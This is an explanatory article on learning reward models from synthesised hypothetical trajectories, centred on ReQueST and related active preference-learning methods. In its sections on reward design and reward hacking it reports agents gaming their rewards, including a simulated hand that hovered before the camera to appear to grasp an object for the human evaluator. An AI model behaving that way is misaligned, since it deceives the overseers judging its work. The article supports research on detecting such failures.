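# Learning reward models from synthesised queries to simulated users

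## Why would an agent ask about behaviour that never happened?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect higher rewards. For a board game, a programmer can write a rule for assigning rewards in a few lines. Nobody has a rule that works reliably for driving a car or tidying a table, so researchers often ask people to judge behaviour and then use those judgments to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how much reward a person would give to a behaviour.

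Reward models usually learn from people's judgements of what an agent actually did. In a smaller group of methods, a computer makes up a sequence of events, a person rates it, and the reward model learns from the rating before any agent is deployed. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the main example, ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization").

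### An agent, a goal and a trap

In one of the tasks on which Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST, an agent moves around a square with sides of length 1. There is a round goal region towards the lower left and a round trap towards the upper right. The *state* is the agent's position, given as a pair of coordinates. The *action* is a velocity, and since the agent can move at most 0.01 per step, crossing the square diagonally takes more than 140 steps. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

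The *reward function* gives each step +1 if it ends inside the goal, −10 if it ends inside the trap, and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximise the total. A path with one step in the trap and twelve in the goal scores 2, while a path that avoids the trap and spends one step in the goal scores 1, so the reward function ranks the first path higher. Whether that ranking is right depends on what the person wants and what the trap represents. The *true reward* is the reward function that the user has in mind or, in many experiments, the one that the experimenter has programmed.

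### Why people struggle to write rewards down

Even experts get reward design wrong on easy tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experienced practitioners to train an agent in a simple gridworld, where the agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these, 53% wrote reward functions whose optimal behaviour differed significantly from what they intended. The experts tended to set rewards according to how good one state and action were relative to others, whereas a learning algorithm adds rewards up over time. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving and found flaws in nearly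 all of them.

An agent that optimises a flawed reward will often find the flaw. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue block.

Language models can now write reward code, and the result typically far surpasses what people write by hand, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems that propose a reward, train an agent on it and revise. The same work also shows how much room for error remains in the rewards that come with the standard test tasks. For a simulated humanoid that should walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters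 found all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. (The raters were two of the authors, so this is a small check, but a humanoid rocking in place is not a borderline case of walking.)

Krakovna and colleagues point out that judging whether an outcome is good is often easier than specifying it in advance, which is the main argument for learning a reward model. This argument does not hold for every task. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated strongly with the benchmark's score for robot arms doing jobs like pressing a button (0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36). Success in assisting patients can depend on contact force, which video does not show.

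### Labels and comparisons

A *query* is any question about behaviour that a method puts to the user. A *label query* shows one trajectory and asks for a rating or a category for each step. In ReQueST the user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, and neural networks learn to predict the label. Each category has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward is the average of the three, weighted by the predicted probabilities. In the navigation task, a step predicted to be 70% good, 20% neutral and 10% unsafe has a reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.3, so a 10% chance of being in the trap outweighs a 70% chance of being at the goal.

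The user never supplies the reward values. Reddy and colleagues chose +1 and −10 for navigation so that the agent would avoid the trap, and +10 and −1 for a car-racing game so that it would not drive too cautiously. The method therefore still involves some reward design by hand. A concern from the study of experts also applies here. If people go wrong by rating steps one at a time while the agent maximises a sum, then asking them to rate steps one at a time may lead to the same mistake. Coarse categories probably reduce this problem but do not rule it out.

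In a *comparison query*, the user sees two trajectories, or two segments, and chooses the one they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers used 900 such answers, given in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which a reward seems hard to write.

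Turning choices into rewards takes a formula that links the two. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from paired comparisons that is closely related to chess ratings. The probability that the user prefers trajectory *A* to trajectory *B* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(A)}}{e^{\hat{R}(A)} + e^{\hat{R}(B)}}$$

where $\hat{R}(A)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of *A*. Take the two paths from the navigation task, with totals of 2 and 1. The formula gives $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 0.73$, a 73% chance that the user prefers the first. Only the difference counts, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%.

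Training works backwards from the user's choices to the unknown rewards, adjusting the predicted rewards until the formula makes those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. If the user picks the first path the penalty is about 0.31, and if the user picks the second it is about 1.31, so a surprising answer shifts the reward model more. People sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, ranked trajectories better when it replaced the formula with a network that takes in both videos together and predicts the preference directly.

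Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. When they replaced the people with a program, comparisons also worked much better than scores on simulated robots, because the scale of the rewards varied so much. Neither format was consistently better on Atari video games. However, a comparison doesn't show which step made the difference. A user can show where the trap is by labelling the steps of a path through it, but not by rejecting the whole path.

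A *simulated user* is a program that answers queries in a person's place, usually by looking up the true reward. The one described above chose whichever segment had the higher true total reward. For the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues built one that checks whether a step ends in the goal, the trap or neither. Simulated users cost almost nothing, and because the experimenter knows the true reward, they can measure the reward model's error exactly. All the experiments in the original ReQueST work used simulated users.

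### How a learned reward goes wrong

Learning the reward does not prevent *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that scores high on the reward model but low on the true reward. An agent that maximises a reward model will tend to find whatever behaviour the model overrates. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues recount, a simulated hand that should have grasped an object hovered between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the human evaluator to be grasping it.

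Reward hacking can also come from answers that are correct but cover too little. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their queries at the beginning of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long, repetitive volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the early clips did not show what a better player would do. They concluded that people should give feedback while the agent learns, so that they see new behaviour as it appears.

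A gap like this becomes worse under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in deployment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for rewards written by hand. Designers make sure that the reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind, and then the agent encounters a new kind of terrain. A reward model has the same weakness, since people's answers constrain it only around the behaviour they saw. Reddy and colleagues built an extreme shift into the navigation task. The agent starts at the lower-left corner, (0, 0), in training and at the upper-right corner, (1, 1), in the test, where it has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

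### Picking a query and synthesising one

People's time is limited, so an agent should choose its questions carefully. In *active learning*, the learning algorithm chooses which data people label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a toy example with 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels got 70% of the remaining points right, compared with 90% when it was trained on 30 labels for the points it was least certain about.

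In that example the algorithm picks its queries from a pool of existing points. Most active reward learning with recorded behaviour also picks from a pool. Christiano and colleagues drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as they meant to show, and kept the pairs for which several reward models' predictions of the user's answer differed most. *Query synthesis* instead constructs each question from scratch by optimisation or generation, guided by some score of how useful the answer would be.

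Synthesis is one of the oldest ideas in active learning. Settles recounts how Baum and Lang, in 1992, had a neural network generate images of handwritten characters for people to identify. Many were hybrids of several characters that nobody could recognise, and researchers turned to picking queries from real data partly to avoid questions like these. Synthesis did better where no person had to answer. In 2004, King and colleagues let a robot design experiments on yeast, choosing the strain and the mixture of nutrients, and cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments. Even an odd mixture gave a usable result, because the robot only needed to know whether the yeast grew. A human user needs a question that makes sense, which is more or less guaranteed only when the behaviour was recorded rather than invented.

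### The trap that nobody has visited

An agent might give up that guarantee because its record of real behaviour can leave out states it needs to ask about. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) explains that an agent starting from (0, 0) finds the goal almost at once and then fails to continue exploring, so it is unlikely to record a single step inside the trap. If the record contains no such steps, a cleverer rule for picking queries from it doesn't help, and the user, who knows the trap is bad, is never asked about it. The reward model then has to extrapolate to the rest of the square. Since the good steps lay up and to the right of the start, it can predict high rewards further in that direction, where the trap is.

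One could send the agent into the trap on purpose. This is harmless in a simulation, where interleaving feedback with learning, as Christiano and colleagues recommend, would work fine. Outside a simulation, it may do serious harm. Leike and Reddy describe a mobile robot that drives into a ditch and an agent that writes an embarrassing email to its user's boss. If people can only judge what the agent has done, it has to do something harmful at least once before anyone can label that behaviour as harmful. With a synthesised query, the computer places a hypothetical agent inside the trap and the user can label it "unsafe" without a real agent having to go there.

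Some situations are worth asking about because they are rare, whether or not they are dangerous to visit. Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train continue towards the people ahead or divert it towards the people on another track. A driver who minimises the number of people harmed and a driver who refuses to divert harm onto anyone act alike if, in every recorded case, one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. Labelling more of these cases will not reveal which reward function the user holds, but a single question about a case with five people ahead and one on the other track will.

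All this assumes that the computer can predict the result of a hypothetical action. For the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues programmed that knowledge in by hand. For the car-racing game, they learned it from recorded driving, and they acknowledge that collecting such recordings can itself put an agent in unsafe states. They respond that one set of recordings can serve many later tasks, so the burden per task is small, and that recordings of careful experts or past accidents could replace random exploration.

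## How did earlier methods choose their questions?

Two years before ReQueST, a group of roboticists was already asking people about invented behaviour. They had a computer make up pairs of drives for a simulated car and asked people which drive they preferred. At about the same time, researchers in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) used a simpler method. They recorded the agent acting and showed people the clips on which their reward models disagreed most.

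### Cutting down a space of rewards

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, treated the reward of a whole trajectory $\xi$ as a weighted sum:

$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a *feature*, a number that hand-written code computes from the trajectory. The driving simulator that this group has used in several studies has four features: the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its speed, its heading, and how close it came to another vehicle. The programmer supplies the features, so only the weights $w$ are unknown. One passenger might put most of the weight on speed and another on keeping clear of other cars.

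The method keeps a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer to a comparison query. If the user prefers trajectory *A* to trajectory *B*, the method multiplies the probability of each possible $w$ by the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer. It calculates this chance with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips, with $w \cdot \phi$ as the total reward. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the missing amount is the *volume removed*. Dividing by the new total makes them add up to 1 again.

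A good question, on this view, removes a lot of volume whichever way the user answers. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the search for the next question as

$$\max_{x^0,\,u_R,\,u_A,\,u_B}\ \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A \succ B \mid w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B \succ A \mid w)]\,\big\}$$

The two terms inside the braces are the volumes removed by the two possible answers, averaged over the current distribution. Taking the minimum scores each question by its less useful answer. The method searches over the starting state $x^0$, the actions $u_R$ of the other agents in the scene, and two sequences of actions, $u_A$ and $u_B$, for the car itself. A known function gives the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, so each candidate could happen in the simulator. A standard optimiser adjusts all these variables together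 until the score stops rising.

This is query synthesis in the full sense. Nobody has driven either trajectory, and the program has even invented the traffic. Sadigh and colleagues found that in the driving task their method approached the desired reward faster than methods that chose queries passively or did not synthesise them, and they followed this with a study on real people. (Anca Dragan worked on both this method and ReQueST, so the family resemblance is no accident.)

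### Ten questions at a time

Synthesising questions is slow because the computer has to run the optimiser and draw fresh samples from the distribution over weights before each one, while the user waits. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), 15 people trained a robot arm by answering questions chosen by volume removal. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the delay.

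Generating questions in batches reduces the waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh generated ten at once, but then the answer to the first can't influence the second, so the user has to answer more questions in total. The ten are also hard to choose, because the highest-scoring questions tend to be near-copies of each other, and answering one makes the other nine mostly redundant.

To get around this, they drew 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance, computed the difference in features for each pair, and kept the 200 pairs with the highest scores. They then compared four ways of choosing ten of the 200. Greedy selection takes the ten highest-scoring pairs, even if some are redundant. Medoid selection sorts the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each. Boundary medoid selection does the same using only the pairs on the outer edge of the set, which spreads the choices out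 further. Successive elimination finds the two pairs that are most alike, drops the lower-scoring one, and repeats until ten remain.

For the first and last of these, they proved that the method removes at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, given $b\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions, where $b$ is the batch size. To guarantee 95% of that volume with batches of ten, the user might have to answer 30 times as many questions. The bound is so loose because the proof counts only the best question in each batch.

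Drawing 500,000 pairs in advance also makes synthesising a query more like picking one from a pool, because the program no longer optimises each question from scratch. But the pool consists of random trajectories that no agent has carried out, so it can include crashes and near misses that would be missing from a record of sensible driving.

### The highest-scoring question was useless

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question that shows the user two identical trajectories, even though the user's answer reveals nothing.

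Suppose a passenger mostly cares about either speed or keeping her distance, and each hypothesis has probability 0.5. The program shows her the same drive twice. Under either hypothesis she picks at random, so each probability is multiplied by 0.5 and drops to 0.25. This halves the total probability, or volume, but because both hypotheses shrink by the same factor, rescaling returns each to 0.5.

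Next, the program shows her a fast drive close to other cars and a slow drive well away from them. If she cares about speed, she picks the fast one with probability 0.9, and if she cares about distance, with probability 0.1. Suppose she picks the fast one. The weights on the two hypotheses drop from 0.5 each to 0.45 and 0.05. This again removes half the volume, but after rescaling the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The program has learned a good deal about her, yet volume removal gives this question the same score as the useless one.

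This is because the score depends only on the *average* probability of each answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues use the expected volume removed instead of the minimum. If $p$ is the probability of the first answer, averaged over the hypotheses, the expected volume removed is $2p(1-p)$ and the minimum is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Both peak at 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. An average of 0.5 can mean that the two kinds of passenger would answer differently, or that neither knows what to answer.

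*Information gain* separates the two cases. It measures how far the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights, and it equals

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\,[H(q \mid w)]$$

where $q$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. For two possible answers with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, $H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is how unsure the user herself would be, averaged over the hypotheses. For the identical pair both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the second pair the program is just as unsure, but a passenger of either kind answers 90/10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

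| Pair shown | Chance of picking the first if she wants speed | Chance if she wants distance | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical drives | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Fast and close, or slow and far | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| A lopsided pair | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.30 bits |

The last row is worse for volume removal than a tie. A question that would teach the program something scores below one that cannot. (One line of the printed proof takes the averages in a different order, which would give the second pair 0.18 instead of 0.50. The identical pair comes out on top either way.)

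Volume removal's objective has many separate peaks, and the optimiser usually gets stuck on one of the lower ones. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the questions at those lower peaks can be more informative than the one at the highest, so the method worked because its optimiser failed to find the maximum. Even when the two options in a question differed, though, they were often hard to tell apart. If a household robot has only narrowed its user's preferred speed to between 0 and 10 metres per second, it might ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Her answer would halve the range if she could tell the two speeds apart perfectly, but a real user would be guessing.

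Switching scores adds almost no computing time, since both take time of the same order. Information gain also gives a natural point at which to stop. If each question carries a penalty, such as for the user's time, the program can subtract it from the expected gain and stop once the result is negative for even the best remaining question.

Unlike volume removal, information gain has no guarantee for choosing questions one at a time. The group claimed a similar guarantee for it in 2019, but Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the claim in 2020 because information gain lacks a mathematical property (adaptive submodularity) that the argument needs when each question depends on earlier answers. They added that the guarantee for volume removal means little too, since it concerns the volume removed before rescaling. A program can remove half the volume with every question and learn nothing, as the example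 of the identical drives shows.

### Which score taught more?

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores with simulated users on four tasks: the driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, a robot arm that reaches past an obstacle, and an abstract control problem. For each task they drew 100 random sets of true weights and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks.

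Information gain did better partly because its questions got fewer "wrong" answers, especially early on. The simulated users answered at random in proportion to the rewards, so they often gave the wrong answer when two options were nearly equal. Adding an "About Equal" option helped volume removal a good deal, because a pair of identical options then no longer had the highest score, but information gain still did better.

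In these experiments the program chose from 500,000 ready-made pairs, so the optimiser could not get stuck at a local maximum. This could have made volume removal look worse than it was in ordinary use. But information gain also won when the researchers repeated the comparison on three of the tasks with continuous optimisation, which mostly settles that concern. The simulated users raise a concern that is harder to dismiss, because they followed exactly the choice formula that the program assumed. Information gain relies on that formula to predict which questions a user will find easy, and real people may not follow it.

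The same work therefore tested the methods with people, 15 on the driving and tossing tasks and 12 on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart when the questions came from information gain. After those two tasks, they watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

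The groups were small, and the researchers had asked everyone to rank the features beforehand to keep their answers consistent, which probably made people answer more as the formula predicts than they otherwise would have. Still, the human results are in the same direction as the simulated ones, and there is a clear mathematical reason to expect that. Citing later work by Habibian and colleagues, Bıyık and colleagues mention one drawback, which is that easy questions can leave people thinking the robot has understood less than it has.

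A comparison query yields at most one bit, because it has two possible answers, while a demonstration can carry much more. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, ten questions after one demonstration did as well as 30 questions without a demonstration in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft, and 20 with the robot arm. They also proved that, when the program chooses its questions by information gain, demonstrations should come first, since what they reveal can then guide the questions.

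*Learning Preferences* (2022), a thesis from the same group, extends information-based questions to home robots and lower-body exoskeletons. The APReL software library lets researchers run this family of methods on any simulation that follows the widely used OpenAI Gym interface.

### Asking about what the agent has just done

A neural network that takes Atari screens as input has too many weights for anyone to keep a careful probability distribution over them. Christiano and colleagues instead trained three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the answers so far, and treated disagreement among them as a rough sign of uncertainty.

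Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned to maximise the average prediction of the three models, the program cut its recent behaviour into clips and sent pairs of them to the user, and the models trained on the answers. The program kept the tenth of its sampled pairs on which the three models' predictions of the user's choice had the highest variance. For the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons used clips from an agent that had not yet learned anything. The program asked questions less and less often as training went on.

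Ensemble disagreement avoids the flaw in volume removal. If the two clips are identical, all three models predict 50%, the variance is zero, and the pair goes to the bottom of the list. If the models predict 90%, 80% and 10%, the variance is about 0.13 and the pair goes near the top. Much like information gain, disagreement favours questions on which the candidate reward models make conflicting predictions over questions on which they are all unsure.

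Disagreement was nevertheless a weak guide. Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation in which they removed this part of the method and had the program choose pairs at random. A simulated user gave 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In some tasks, the program performed worse when it chose by disagreement than when it chose at random. They called the measure a crude approximation and said that ideally a program would choose questions by the expected value of the information the answers would provide.

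In a follow-up on nine Atari games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that choosing clips by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random and slowed down updates to the reward model. They therefore picked clips at random.

Choosing questions carefully may still help neural reward models, despite these results. Three networks trained on overlapping answers may all make the same mistake, in which case the program never asks about it. The pairs that produce the most disagreement may also be unusual ones, whose answers are of little use for predicting the behaviour that the agent goes on to learn. We can't tell from either experiment which explanation is right. In the robotics work, the program was estimating only a handful of weights and could track its uncertainty about them quite closely, so the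 success of information gain there is weak evidence that disagreement among three networks will identify the right questions.

There was also less to gain from choosing questions carefully when a few thousand random ones were cheap to answer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Careful selection is more useful if each answer needs an expert, or if random clips almost never show the behaviour that matters.

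### Questions that neither approach could ask

The robotics methods can ask about behaviour that has never happened, but only in terms of the features they start with. Suppose a passenger hates hard braking. None of the four driving features measures it directly, so however many pairs she compares, and however well they are chosen, the program can only model her answers using position, speed, heading and distance. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features are restrictive, while less structured ones need enormous amounts of data. They therefore used a more flexible statistical model of the reward and still chose the questions actively.

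These methods also need to know the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to each action. A simulator provides the dynamics for a toy car or a simulated arm, but the search can still require too much computation. When Bıyık and colleagues repeated their comparison with continuous optimisation, they left out the robot arm because its large action space made optimising trajectories impractical.

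Deep reinforcement learning doesn't need hand-made features, because the network works directly from the screen or the robot's sensors. It doesn't need to know the dynamics either, because the agent acts and the program records the result. But this means people can only judge what the agent has already done. Ibarz and colleagues ran into this limitation in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which random exploration rarely gets far. With preferences alone, the agent made no progress. Its clips were too similar for the user to convey anything useful, and choosing clips by disagreement among reward models could not have helped, since no clip showed the agent doing well.

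Their remedy was to have an expert play first. The demonstrations led the agent to parts of the game it would not have found by itself, and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. This works when somebody can show the agent what to do, but it is less attractive for the trap in the navigation task, because the demonstrator would have to enter it.

The two approaches could be combined by inventing new situations and asking users about them to train a neural reward model. Christiano and colleagues gave a reason why this is hard. Earlier work on comparing trajectories had assumed that the agent could start in any reasonable state, but when states are high-dimensional, as images are, most random states are unreachable. A random grid of coloured pixels is almost certainly not a screen from *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a user could not judge it, just as users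 could not identify Baum and Lang's hybrid characters. Before a program can ask about a screen that nobody has visited, it needs a way to generate screens that the game could produce.

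## How does ReQueST build a query from scratch?

ReQueST generates screens from a model of the environment, which it learns from recordings. Reddy and colleagues then search that model for hypothetical behaviour that would be worth asking about. The algorithm runs in this order:

1. An agent acts in the environment with no user present, and the program trains a model of the environment on the recordings.
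2. The program trains a first reward model on a few demonstrations with a label on every step. The demonstrations can be suboptimal.
3. The program synthesises four trajectories, each of which maximises a different score.
4. The user labels every step of these trajectories good, neutral or unsafe.
5. The program retrains the reward model on all the labels so far and goes back to step 3, until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
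6. An agent enters the real environment and plans its actions with the two models.

### A model of what could happen

The recordings from step 1 contain states and actions but no rewards. They are enough to fit two probability distributions. One covers the states in which a trajectory can start, $p(s_0)$. The other is the *dynamics model*, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together they give the log-likelihood of a whole trajectory $\tau$:

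$$\log p(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This sum does not depend on how likely anyone is to choose the actions. A car that swerves off the road can score as well as one that keeps to its lane, as long as it moves as the dynamics model predicts for that steering. So the program can include reckless driving in a query without the recklessness itself lowering the score.

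In Car Racing, each state is an image. Reddy and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network (the encoder) compresses each image into a short list of numbers and another (the decoder) turns the list back into an image. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, predicts how the list changes when the car steers, accelerates or brakes.

Compression partly solves the problem of the random pixel grid. The decoder was trained only to produce game screens, so a much larger share of the compressed lists decode to something a person can recognise. Compression also makes the search space far smaller. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of ReQueST for a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. Each frame has 96 × 72 pixels in three colours, or 20,736 numbers, and the encoder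 reduces the history of frames to 1,024 numbers.

A learned dynamics model makes small errors at every step, and these build up over a long trajectory. Rahtz and colleagues therefore trained theirs on predictions up to 150 steps ahead to keep its predictions coherent. The model still could not reliably predict things that were missing from its input. In one version of the game, the agent must not touch red blocks. If no block was visible in the first frame, the model put blocks in arbitrary places, so the researchers always started the agent where it could see them.

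### The reward classifier

The reward model is an ensemble of four neural networks. Each network takes a step, meaning a state, an action and the next state, and outputs three probabilities, for good, neutral and unsafe. The predicted reward is the same weighted average over the categories $c$ as before, now also taken over the networks $i$:

$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ \sum_{c} r_c\, p_i(c \mid s,a,s')$$

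In the navigation task, average probabilities of 0.60 good, 0.35 neutral and 0.05 unsafe give a predicted reward of 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.1. Moving one percentage point from neutral to unsafe lowers the reward to 0.

Training is ordinary classification, with the same logarithmic penalty for surprising answers as in comparison queries. The penalty is 0.51 if the user labels the step above "good" and 3.0 if the user labels it "unsafe". The first query that lands in a hidden trap therefore changes the networks a great deal.

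The demonstrations in step 2 give this process a starting point. Three of the four scores in step 3 depend on the current reward model, and an untrained model would send the search in more or less random directions. Even clumsy demonstrations are useful if each step is labelled accurately, because the networks learn from the labels and do not imitate the behaviour.

### Why the ideal score is out of reach

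The best question is the one whose answer improves the agent's later behaviour most. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the *value of information*. To compute it for one candidate trajectory, a program would have to go through every way the user might label the steps. For each one, it would retrain the reward model, work out how the agent would then behave, and evaluate that behaviour under every reward function the user might still have in mind. A trajectory of ten steps can be labelled in $3^{10}$ = 59,049 ways, and the program would have to repeat the whole calculation each time it changed the trajectory slightly to see whether the value increased.

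Information gain, which the robotics researchers used, is easier to compute than the value of a label but isn't the same. Suppose it is unclear from the reward model whether a far corner of the square is neutral or unsafe. A label would resolve that uncertainty and so provide information. But if the goal lies in the other direction, the agent stays out of that corner either way, so the label has no value.

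Reddy and colleagues replace the value of information with four scores that are quick to compute. Each is called an *acquisition function*, written $J(\tau)$.

### Four scores for a hypothetical trajectory

One of the scores looks for steps on which the four networks disagree. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average of their predictions. The disagreement on a step is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

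and averaging it over the steps of the trajectory gives $J_u(\tau)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are equal.

Suppose two networks put 0.9 on "good" and two put 0.1, with the rest on "neutral". The average is 0.5 for each category. A network that puts 0.9 on "good" diverges from the average by 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats, the unit for information measured with natural logarithms. By symmetry the other two networks diverge by the same amount, so the disagreement is 0.37. Now suppose all four networks put 0.5 on "good" and 0.5 on "neutral". The average is the same, but every network matches it, so the disagreement is 0.

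A step of the second kind may be ambiguous. If a car has two wheels on the grass and the user calls this good half the time and neutral the other half, four well-trained networks should all predict 0.5, and more labels will not change that. With a step of the first kind, at least two of the networks must be wrong, and a label will show which.

0.37 nats is 0.53 bits, the same as the information gain from the useful pair of drives in the passenger example. They match because the average divergence from the mean prediction equals the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is the formula for information gain with four equally likely hypotheses. So $J_u$ is the roboticists' score, but it uses only four networks, a very small sample, to represent the whole distribution over rewards.

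If all four networks extrapolate from the good steps near the start and put 0.95 on "good" inside the trap, the disagreement there is zero. A second score deals with this by looking for the highest predicted reward:

$$J_+(\tau) = \sum_{t} \hat{R}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Maximising $J_+$ produces the behaviour that the reward model currently rates best. The user's feedback then either confirms that rating or reveals a *false positive*, a bad state or behaviour that the reward model rates as good. ReQueST is supposed to catch reward hacking this way, before an agent is deployed.

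Maximising the opposite score, $J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau)$, sends the hypothetical agent wherever the reward model predicts the worst outcome. Leike and Reddy explain that this adds potentially unsafe behaviour to the training data, so the reward model can learn about unsafe states. These queries should also reveal where the reward model is too cautious. A deployed agent that wrongly predicts −10 for a shortcut will avoid it and never produce evidence against the prediction. If a query shows a hypothetical agent taking the shortcut, the user can label it neutral.

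The last score ignores the reward model and looks for trajectories unlike those that the user has already labelled. If $D$ is the set of labelled trajectories and $d$ measures how far apart the states of two trajectories are, then

$$J_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau' \in D} d(\tau, \tau')$$

This score covers regions where the networks agree on a middling prediction that is wrong. The other three scores miss these regions because they favor high predicted reward, low predicted reward, or disagreement between the networks.

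One might try to save the user's time by adding the four scores together and synthesising a single trajectory. But $J_+$ and $J_-$ would cancel exactly, leaving only disagreement and novelty. ReQueST optimises each score separately and so gets four different queries per round. (The scores are not equally useful everywhere: their worth varies with the task and with how much labelled data there already is.)

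### Searching for the trajectory

ReQueST builds a query by adjusting a trajectory rather than picking one from a pool of clips. It starts with a rough trajectory, calculates how the score would change if each number in it rose slightly, adjusts all the numbers slightly to raise the score, and repeats. This is gradient ascent, the same procedure that trains neural networks, except that here the networks stay fixed and their input changes.

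Left to itself, gradient ascent would soon leave the real world behind. The full objective therefore includes the log-likelihood:

$$\max_{z_0,\,a_0,\,z_1,\,a_1,\,\dots,\,z_T}\ J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $z_t$ is the state at step $t$, in compressed form if the states are images, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is a number that the researchers choose for each task. The program treats the states as variables separate from the actions, so it can change $z_5$ without changing the actions that were supposed to lead to it. The only constraint on $z_5$ is the penalty for departing from what the dynamics model predicts.

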